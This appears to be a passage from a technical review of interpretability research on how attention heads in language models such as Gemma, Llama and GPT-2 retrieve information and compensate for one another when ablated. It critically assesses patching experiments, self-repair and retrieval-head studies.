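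The model could solve this in two ways. It might update its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, then look up Box R when the question comes. Or it might leave the record unchanged and use the swap only when it answers, by looking up Box S instead of Box R. Oh and Demberg call the second method retrieval-conditioned rebinding. "Binding" refers to Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt's earlier proposal that a model gives a box and its object a shared internal label, or binding ID. In the example, "Box R" and "rabbit" would share the label 0, and "Box S" and "sock" the label 1.

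The researchers first patched the residual stream at different positions and layers to locate the relevant information. In the later layers, information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" to the end of the prompt. If the model had moved the sock to Box R in its record, the information should have passed through the boxes mentioned in the swap instruction, but it didn't. Patching the final colon, where the model answers, also had more effect than patching the full stop after the swap. The full stop carried some information about the box in the question, but no complete record of the new arrangement.

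### Five groups of heads

Oh and Demberg then looked for the heads behind this process. They replaced one head's contribution to another's query or value with the contribution from a prompt where the boxes held different objects, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, they describe the following chain:

| Group | Proposed role | Link to the next group | Heads left after pruning |
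|---|---|---|---|
| E, binding anchor | Writes which box is meant | Values of D | 0 |
| D, swap position transmitter | Passes on information about the swap | Queries of C | 1 |
| C, position updater | Attends to the box that now matters | Values of B | 9 |
| B, dereferencer | Uses the updated label to find the right place | Queries of A | 17 |
| A, answer retriever | Attends to "sock" and raises its logit | Logits | 11 |

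On this account, Group D directs the attention of Group C, and Group C supplies information for Group B to copy.

The search began at the logits and chose the 50 heads with the largest effect as Group A. It then chose 50 heads that send information to Group A, and repeated this step to choose 25, 10 and 10 heads for the remaining groups. Pruning removed every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 38 of the model's 672 heads, counting one that appears in both Group A and Group C.

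To test this circuit, Oh and Demberg replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and checked whether the right object still had the highest logit among the candidates. It did in 89% of 300 new prompts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size, which is about what guessing among three objects would achieve. But the circuit is less complete than its accuracy suggests, because it keeps less than a third of the average margin between the right object and its competitors (2.76, compared with 8.87 in the full model).

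This test shows that the 38 heads are nearly enough to choose the right object, but not that the links in the table are correct. The evidence for the links comes from path patching on groups of heads, and the links can't hold for every pair of heads in those groups. For example, Group D's only remaining head is in layer 17, so it can't send anything to the three of Group C's nine heads that are in layers 0, 8 and 16, because information only moves to later layers.

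Group E disappeared in Gemma-2-9B. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information it was expected to provide may already be in the residual stream or may come from other heads. The average outputs that replaced the removed heads could also supply it. Every prompt has the same layout, so an average over prompts can still encode which box comes first and which second.

### Moving a group's attention

The most direct test of these roles uses a pair of prompts. In the original, the answer, "sock", is the second object mentioned. In the other, Box S comes first and contains the egg, and Box R contains the tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the answer is "egg", the first object mentioned.

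Oh and Demberg replaced one group's attention pattern at the final colon of the original prompt with its pattern from the other prompt. If the group determines which position the model retrieves the answer from, this change should shift the model toward the first object in the original prompt, the rabbit. In Gemma-2-9B, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79 when they replaced Group B's pattern and by 2.17 when they replaced Group A's.

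As a control, the researchers used a second prompt with different objects but the same boxes in the same order. The answer was now "egg", in the same position as "sock". Patching Group B's attention pattern from this prompt raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26. They conclude that Group B selects a position and doesn't bring in an object from the other prompt.

The rise of 6.79 is strong evidence that Group B's attention affects which object the model names. The control is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attention pattern consists only of weights on positions. The original prompt doesn't contain an egg, so even with these weights the heads have no egg to copy, and almost any account would predict a small effect.

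The test also doesn't show that Group B passes a position to Group A. The heads in Group B might attend to "rabbit" and copy it themselves. The researchers could have tested this by patching Group B's attention while holding Group A's fixed. The effect should mostly disappear if Group B works by directing Group A, but remain if Group B copies the word itself.

### Differences between Gemma and Llama

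Oh and Demberg also asked how Group B finds the right position. If its heads match binding IDs, the query at the colon should contain the target label, and the keys at the boxes and objects should contain the labels of those boxes and objects. They averaged queries and keys over many prompts to estimate the direction that separates one label from another, then shifted the query, the keys or both along this direction.

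Shifting the query from label 0 to label 1 should move attention to the other object. Shifting the keys should do the same, because the unchanged query now matches the other object's key. Shifting both should have no effect, because the query again matches the original object's key.

| Change to Group B | Attention shift, Gemma-2-9B | Logit shift, Gemma-2-9B | Attention shift, Llama-3.1-8B | Logit shift, Llama-3.1-8B |
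|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

The attention shift is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention to the other label to attention to the original one. A shift of 2.66 means this ratio grew about 14-fold. Gemma-2-9B behaves as the matching account predicts, except that shifting both still moves the logits somewhat.

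In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query did no more than a random change. Shifting the keys had an effect, but shifting the query as well didn't cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. But a key can attract attention only if the query matches it, so the Llama queries may encode the label in a way that this method doesn't detect. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method assumes a simple linear representation. The pattern is clear in only one of the two Gemma models, since in the 12-billion-parameter version shifting the query changed attention by only 0.26.

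The circuits themselves performed well in all four models:

| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random sets | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Group E kept eight heads in Gemma-3-12B, one in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other two. Group A's role also differed. In the models other than Gemma-2-9B, patching Group A's attention raised the logit of "egg" and lowered that of "rabbit". Oh and Demberg take this as a sign that Group A retrieves the object itself, but it is hard to see how attention weights alone could introduce a word that isn't in the prompt.

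### How the search shapes the circuit

Oh and Demberg used a greedy search, fixing the heads in one group before looking for the heads that send information to them. This can miss heads that matter only in combination. Suppose two heads both carry information about the swap, and either one is enough for Group C. Both then get a score near zero, so the search drops them and never looks for the heads that supply them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that, in general, ranking components by their individual patching effects can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their circuits may leave out backup components.

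The five roles also come from earlier work by Nikhil Prakash and others, who proposed them in 2024 for entity tracking without explicit changes of state. Oh and Demberg chose the heads by their own measurements, but kept the order of the groups and followed that work in fixing how many heads to select. A search for five groups will return five groups even if the model uses three or eight. Pruning can partly correct this, as the loss of Group E shows, but it can only remove groups and cannot add any that the search missed.

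Short, uniform prompts make path patching possible, because each word in one prompt has to correspond to a word in the other. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with one-token names. Oh and Demberg used boxes named with single letters, and one swap. When they repeated the coarse tracing with five boxes and an extra swap, they got similar results, but they didn't search for a new circuit in that setting. A long report contains many names and few fixed positions, so a model may need other heads to find the right name, or may not use the same links between heads.

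### Lookbacks

Experiments on the residual stream can test whether two pieces of information have to match, even when researchers don't know which heads carry them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran such tests, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

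Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the position of "beer", alongside the information the model will need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the end of the prompt when the question mentions Bob and the bottle. An attention head at the end can then match the pointer to the address and retrieve what is stored there. They call this a lookback. In ordinary induction, by contrast, a head copies information about a word only to the next position.

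The model uses two lookbacks in a row. The first retrieves the mark of the right drink, such as "first drink", and the second uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer".

To test the second lookback, the researchers took a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. They paired it with a story whose answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the vector at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time:

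- After layer 56, the model answered "tea". The vector already contained the word.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The vector contained "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the coffee story.

The answer "beer" is hard to explain if the vector contains only a word to copy. This answer shows that the model first determines a location and then retrieves what is there.

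Prakash and colleagues also tested the match between pointer and address by replacing the vectors at the people and containers with ones from a story where the order was reversed. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the model named the other drink. When they let those vectors update, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched.

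A third lookback appeared in stories that say one person can see what the other does. Patching the sentence that says this changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and patching the later words changed it only after layer 31. From layers 24 to 31, neither patch changed the answer alone, but the two together did. Someone who patched only one place at a time would have concluded that the information had disappeared in those layers.

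These results strongly support the claim that retrieval depends on a relation between separately stored pieces of information. But Prakash and colleagues tested links between positions and layers, not between named heads. They suggested which heads are involved by measuring how closely the heads' query and value matrices align with the relevant parts of the residual stream, but they did not patch the path from any one head to another.

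The results held in a model with 405 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. On another set of stories, the researchers found a similar mechanism at similar layers, but the model stored the pointers in different parts of the residual stream. A connection found with one kind of prompt may therefore not be the one the model uses for another.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* argues that two kinds of head carry out retrieval together, rather than retrieval heads being independently responsible for it. In a list of entries such as "scallops:84", a gather head collects the contents of each line at the line break. An aggregate head then attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks and retrieves the value from the line break whose entry matches the question.

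The researchers found the pair in Llama-3.1-8B by cutting the model down to its first 18 layers and removing all but one head from each of the last two. They tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions where the model has to give the letter of the right option:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gather head and aggregate head | 66.32% |
| Aggregate head only | 24.36% |
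| Gather head only | 25.59% |
| Neither | 25.56% |

Guessing would give 25%, so losing either head is as bad as losing both. This matches the serial row of the earlier table, but it would also fit an AND circuit in which the last MLP needs both heads' outputs.

A further experiment makes that alternative less likely. When the researchers restricted the gather head to attending within each answer option, and the aggregate head to attending to the last token of each option, accuracy stayed the same. In the shortened model, the aggregate head is the only attention head in the last layer, so whatever the gather head writes at the options can reach the final position only through the aggregate head. The researchers inferred this link and didn't patch the path, but the inference is strong as long as the restricted gather head writes nothing useful at the final position.

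In the full model, the aggregate head depends less exclusively on the gather head. With a dictionary of 20 entries, accuracy was 85.6% with all heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. If the aggregate head depended entirely on this gather head, removing the gather head should lower accuracy at least as much as removing the aggregate head. Probably other heads also gather information, or the aggregate head can partly work without that information. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing both heads from the full model, so the serial result applies only to the shortened model.

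### Task heads and retrieval heads

A model also has to work out what the question asks for before it can find the answer. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads that do this. Their method starts from the answer's logit and traces back how much each earlier activation contributed to it. They call heads "task heads" if their contribution came mainly from the words of the question, and "retrieval heads" if it came mainly from the answer in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contributions from the question peaked in the middle layers and contributions from the answer in later ones.

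This order would allow task heads to tell retrieval heads what to look for. But the researchers tested the two kinds of head separately:

- For task heads, they saved the heads' outputs on a question such as where someone was born. They then added these outputs while the model processed another person's biography with no question. Llama gave the requested kind of information 94.75% of the time, compared with 18% when they used random heads.
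- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. Llama reproduced the title with a recall of 93.45%, compared with 15.94% for random heads.

Together these results show that task heads can specify a question and that retrieval heads can copy what they attend to, but not that the task heads direct the retrieval heads. In the poem experiment, the researchers set the attention themselves, which is the job a task head would have to do. Path patching from the task heads to the retrieval heads' queries would test the link. If the link exists, replacing only the signal along that path with one from a different question should make the retrieval heads attend to a different part of the biography.

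The heads that specify the task also differ between tasks. Task heads from question answering didn't work for translation, for which Kahardipraja and colleagues found a separate set of 15 heads. If task heads do guide retrieval heads, the same retrieval head may receive signals from different task heads in different tasks.

### The heads that copy the answer

All these accounts still end with heads that attend to the answer, or to a position that stores it, and write it out. A supporter of the independent-heads view could argue that these heads carry out retrieval and that everything before them is preparation. The name movers fit this description well, giving the right name 59% of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues applied these heads' output-value matrices to the vector of a name, that name was among the five most probable tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with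 less than 20% for an average head.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) notes that researchers can also identify gather and aggregate heads by removing one head at a time and measuring the drop in performance. One aggregate head also works in another model. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* describes a copy of Llama-3.1-8B in which state-space layers learned to imitate each original layer. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for the original. Putting back a single aggregate head raised the copy's score to 44%, and adding a second one from the same layer raised it to 50%.

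These results support the independent-heads view of the copying step. But the transplanted head worked in a model whose other layers had learned to reproduce the signals it normally receives. In the shortened Llama model, the same head was useless without its gather head. The name movers copied "John" as readily as "Mary" once the S-inhibition heads directed their attention to it.

There is direct evidence that copying heads rely on other heads to find the answer in short prompts, but not in long ones. None of these studies patched the paths into the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found with the needle test. In the Dolores Park example, an experimenter could replace only the signals that reach those heads' queries with signals from a question about a different city. If the heads then stopped attending to the needle, that would show that they depend on earlier components to find it.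 Patching those components one at a time could identify any heads among them.

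## How other heads respond when retrieval heads are removed

When an experimenter removes a head, every later component receives a changed residual stream and may produce a different output. These changes can make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. The model then answers almost as well as before, so the head seems unimportant even though it supplied much of the answer in the intact model.

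McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects that a removal can have. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when the experimenter replaces one component's output and holds all the others at their values from the intact run. The total effect is the change when the other components can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

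$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who ranked heads only by the effect of removing them would place this head below one that adds 0.3 and has no self-repair.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

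Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads removed to see which heads now affected the logits directly, and labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Their original search had missed these heads because it used the intact model. Oh and Demberg's greedy search could also miss backups.

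In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. Both groups apparently respond to the same cue, and the name movers respond first because most of them are in earlier layers.

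Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the errors that remain in it. Under this hypothesis, no head exists specifically for repair, but a later head's output still depends on whether an earlier head has already written the name, a dependence that the coordinated-heads view predicts.

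### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a model. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They suggest that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would favor models that still work when a component fails, but they call this conjecture.

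One study tested recall from training, rather than retrieval from context, using 1,209 unfinished facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In one example, when they replaced the attention output at layer 18, the attention layer at layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

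MLPs also responded to the removal. Some late MLPs in the intact model lower the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less after the researchers replaced an attention layer that promoted that token. At the middle layers, attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the replaced layer was early, and MLPs accounted for nearly all of it when the replaced layer was the 23rd of 32. Much of the Hydra effect therefore comes from MLPs rather than from other heads taking over.

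### How much of a single head's effect returns

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. They found self-repair when they did this to many of the later-layer heads, and they also found it in other model families.

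The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. When the same head was removed, the model sometimes recovered almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes more than all of it, in which case the prediction improved. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but how much it contributed on a token had no clear relation to how much the model lost without it.

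Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

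$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has restored more than a third of the head's effect, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this is only a rough guide. Zero ablation can change the residual stream's norm especially strongly, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the normalisation fixed.

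Another part comes from neurons that lower the answer's logit. If an early head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In tests on one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

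These mechanisms have different implications for whether single heads or interacting heads carry out retrieval. Backup heads take part in retrieval. Normalisation can make two independent heads look like backups for each other. A component that suppresses the answer depends on the retrieval head but doesn't supply the answer.

The interaction formula doesn't distinguish suppression from backup, because both give a positive value. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference and head N subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, which leaves 1.8. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 1.8, removing N raises it by 1.2, and removing both lowers it by 1.8. The interaction is 1.8 − (1.8 − 1.2) = +1.2, even though N can't replace A's contribution.

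### Repair of retrieval heads as models grow

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources of repair separately for retrieval heads. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and selected heads with a version of Wu and colleagues' retrieval score. In GPT-2 XL, they set the outputs of the ten heads with the largest direct contributions to zero. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference:

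| Source of repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads lower the right name less | 0.32 |
| Other heads and MLPs contribute more on balance | 0.51 |
| Normalisation | 0.14 |

Copy-suppression heads attend to the name the model is about to give and lower its logit. They subtracted 0.41 in the intact model, and most of that suppression disappeared when the retrieval heads were removed. Only about half of the repair came from components that might count as backups.

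The researchers then compared six Pythia models. The top ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers estimated the effect of removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the logit difference in each model. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, would restore about 0.55, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before the removal. The largest, with 12 billion, would restore only about 0.12.

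One reason is that the larger model has less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. Other attention heads also respond less in the larger model. In the smallest model, they offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the release of suppression, compared with about 9% in the largest. These percentages come from a separate comparison in which the direct loss was about 0.8.

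This means that removing heads from a larger model should give a result closer to what the heads themselves contribute. GPT-2 small may be an unusually bad case for this method. However, the evidence comes from short sentences with two names. The figures are also net changes, so strong responses from individual heads could cancel each other out.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that apparent self-repair is partly due to opposition already present before ablation. On the same name task, the paper identifies seven heads that respond to changes as it predicts, and all seven push against the answer in the intact model. If this is right, many apparent backup heads are pushing against the answer less because the heads they counteract have been removed.

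### Holding the other heads' attention fixed

An experimenter can separate a head's own effect from compensation by removing it twice, first with the later components held at their normal values and then with those components free to respond. In the first run, no other head can start doing the missing work. The table shows invented losses for a head with three possible relations to a later one:

| Relation to the later head | Loss with later components fixed | Loss with later components free |
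|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 3 | 3 |
| The later head can replace it | 3 | 0 |
| The later head needs its output | 0 | 3 |

Both runs are needed, because a head that others can replace looks useless when later components are free to respond, and a head that another head depends on looks useless when they are fixed. The second case is the problem with pattern-preserving ablation described earlier.

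In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They analysed the model's internal features and found heads that carry information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". They then reduced the signal in those heads' keys that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they reduced it enough, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

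They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to do this. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had been attending elsewhere starts attending to it. They leave a closer test to future work.

The direction of the difference supports this explanation. If the other heads mainly relied on the altered ones to find "Sally", freezing would have kept their attention on it, and the researchers would have needed to change more heads. However, freezing attention patterns doesn't stop heads from copying different information, or MLPs and the normalisation from responding, so the comparison measures only compensation through changes in attention patterns. It also comes from a brief note that doesn't identify the heads that take over.

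Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. They suggested that models may always rely on particular heads for such basic tasks. The Haiku result suggests otherwise for induction, perhaps because a larger model has more heads that can find the same name. Neither observation comes from a systematic test.

### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

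Heads can also share a task over time. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over many answers, so their scores don't show whether the same heads retrieve every token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, checked this at each step of the answer. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random string, which the model couldn't have seen in training. They used Wu and colleagues' criterion for copying to decide which heads retrieved the token at each step.

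In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads retrieved at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the heads that retrieved at each step with the 20 that retrieve most often overall. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.35. They conclude that a fixed list misses most of the retrieval activity.

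The index understates the overlap because a set of 13 heads and a set of 20 can't have an index above 13/20, or 0.65. An index of 0.35 corresponds to between eight and nine shared heads, so about two thirds of the heads that retrieve at a typical step are in the fixed top 20.

When Lin and colleagues expanded the fixed list to 100 heads, the index fell to 0.12. They take this as evidence that the heads at each step are not just rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool. But 13 heads and 100 heads can't have an index above 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of the 13 are on the list. The same calculation gives similar results for the other models:

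| Model | Total heads | Heads that ever retrieve | Heads retrieving per step | Of these, in the fixed top 20 | Of these, in the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 238 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 149 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 415 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 172 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 176 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

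The last two columns are estimates, because they are calculated from the average index on the assumption that every step has the average number of heads. They suggest that the retrieving heads change from step to step, but mostly within a pool of 100 or fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 of the 238 heads are outside the top 100, and together they account for only about half a head per step.

In a practical test, a fixed list of heads also did nearly as well as a changing one. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text a model could read before it answered a question. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads anew each time gave an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for fixed heads. Changing the heads also helped slightly in three other models, but fixed heads did better in Llama-3.2-3B.

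### Are the heads at each step irreplaceable?

Lin and colleagues call the heads that retrieve at each step "irreplaceable". To test this, they ran each step once to find those heads, masked them, and ran the step again. Accuracy fell much further than when they masked a similar number of the top fixed heads or of random heads. In a second test, on Llama-3.1-8B with texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 1 to 0 by the time they had masked 20 of the step-specific heads.

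This comparison favours the step-specific heads because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to produce. All of them were attending to that token, while some of the fixed heads were attending elsewhere. Suppose 13 independent heads are active at a step, and each adds 1 to the logit of the right token, which would otherwise be 5 below that of a wrong one. Masking all 13, which are the step-specific group, makes the model choose the wrong token. Masking 13 fixed heads, of which only seven are active at this step, leaves six active heads and the right token ahead by 1. Masking the step-specific group therefore does more damage even though no head affects any other.

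The scoring also exaggerates the damage, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the entire random string. If the string has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reproduces the whole string only about 12% of the time. An accuracy of 0 therefore doesn't mean the model lost all ability to retrieve.

Other heads also partly compensated. When Lin and colleagues masked at least five step-specific heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 fixed heads began retrieving when they had not been before. These figures are averages of the highest count at any step of each answer. They may include heads whose attention didn't move. If masking leads the model to produce a different needle token, a head that was already attending to that token now meets the definition of a retrieval head.

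The results show that the remaining heads can't fully replace a large group of step-specific heads, but not that any one head is irreplaceable. Testing that would require masking the heads one at a time.

### Coordination or a larger pool

The set of active retrieval heads can change from token to token even if each head works independently, so the change alone is not evidence of coordination. For example, one head might copy digits well and another letters, or one might work best near the start of the needle. The independent-heads view can account for this by replacing a fixed list of 20 heads with a pool of 100.

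Lin and colleagues also report that the model's final hidden state predicts which heads will retrieve several tokens later, with a correlation of 0.93 one step ahead. They interpret this as a sign of planning. A shared signal that assigned heads to tokens would be a form of coordination. But the answer always has the same format, so the hidden state may only encode how much of the answer the model has written.

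The heads that start to retrieve after masking are better evidence for the coordinated-heads view. If these heads do shift their attention, they are responding to the loss of the masked heads' output, which independent heads wouldn't do.

Counting tasks can also show whether heads divide the work, because the model has to find several needles. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" in long essays and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many there were. Both models can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first.

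When the models answered immediately, individual heads favoured needles in different positions, but the division was far from strict. Judging by how evenly they spread their attention, the 32 top heads in Qwen and the six top heads in Gemma each effectively covered about 80% of the needles on average. Removing these heads changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads. Heads with different preferences could each contribute to the count without affecting one another, so these results are compatible with either view.

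When the models reasoned first, they listed the needles one after another, and many of the same kind of heads attended mainly to the next needle. Shan and colleagues removed these heads in order of their scores and checked whether the model still listed the right needle next. They used one test case from each of ten texts:

| Model | Heads removed | Right needle listed next |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 10 of 10 |
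| Qwen3-8B | up to 64 | at least 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128 | 4 of 10 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2 | 0 of 10 |

One head in Gemma is nearly indispensable, so removing it alone shows its importance. We would expect this if heads worked independently, although the head may still rely on earlier heads for information about which needle comes next. Gemma also has fewer heads that could take over for a removed one, because only 56 of its heads can attend to the whole prompt.

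Removing a few of Qwen's top heads would make all of them look unnecessary. After such removals, Shan and colleagues found that some heads in later layers attended more to the next needle, much as in the Hydra effect, but they didn't test whether this helps the model find the needle. The model may instead have so many independent heads for the task that half of the 128 are enough. Removing 64 heads also did more damage than the table suggests, since the final count was then wrong in all ten cases.

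Removing the 64 heads again while freezing the later heads' attention patterns at their normal values would help to decide between these explanations. If Qwen then failed to find the next needle, the later heads' change of attention must have made up for the removed heads. If it still found the needle, the remaining heads were already enough without that change.

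## Measuring interactions between heads directly

Freezing part of a model can show that other components respond to a missing head, but not how much each one responds. Measuring that requires comparing a head's effect when the other heads are doing different things. Several papers from 2026 make this comparison, mostly in GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John.

### Patching into a clean run and into a corrupted run

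Vaidyanathan and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in their names. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt names three other people, so no name is repeated. For both prompts, they measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In noising, described earlier, experimenters patch a head's corrupted output into the clean run, and the head's effect is how much the logit difference falls. In denoising, they patch its clean output into the corrupted run, and the effect is how much the logit difference rises.

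It would be natural to treat both numbers as estimates of the head's contribution. To see why they differ, write $Y_{pq}$ for the logit difference when the model reads prompt $p$ and the head's output comes from prompt $q$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The two effects are

$$E_{\text{clean}} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad E_{\text{corrupted}} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

and the interaction is the difference between them:

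$$\text{INT} = E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{corrupted}} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Patching changes one head's output, but the information that bypasses the head in the residual stream still comes from the prompt the model is reading. If later layers simply added the head's output to this information, the head would have the same effect in the clean and corrupted runs. Otherwise, its effect in the clean run equals its effect in the corrupted run plus the interaction.

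Head 9 in layer 9, or L9H9 for short (counting from zero), is one of the three name movers. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. In the table, the effects are the measured averages, but the starting values of 3.5 and 0 are invented:

| Prompt the model reads | Head's output from the clean prompt | Head's output from the corrupted prompt | Effect of the head |
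|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.500 | 3.206 | 0.294 |
| Corrupted | 2.575 | 0.000 | 2.575 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads in the corrupted run, but only the twelfth largest in the clean run. This is probably because other heads can respond to L9H9 in the clean run but not in the corrupted one. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so no backup head can copy the name from it, and no copy-suppression head can attend to the name and lower its logit.

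Other heads show the reverse pattern:

| Head | Role | Effect in the corrupted run | Interaction | Effect in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

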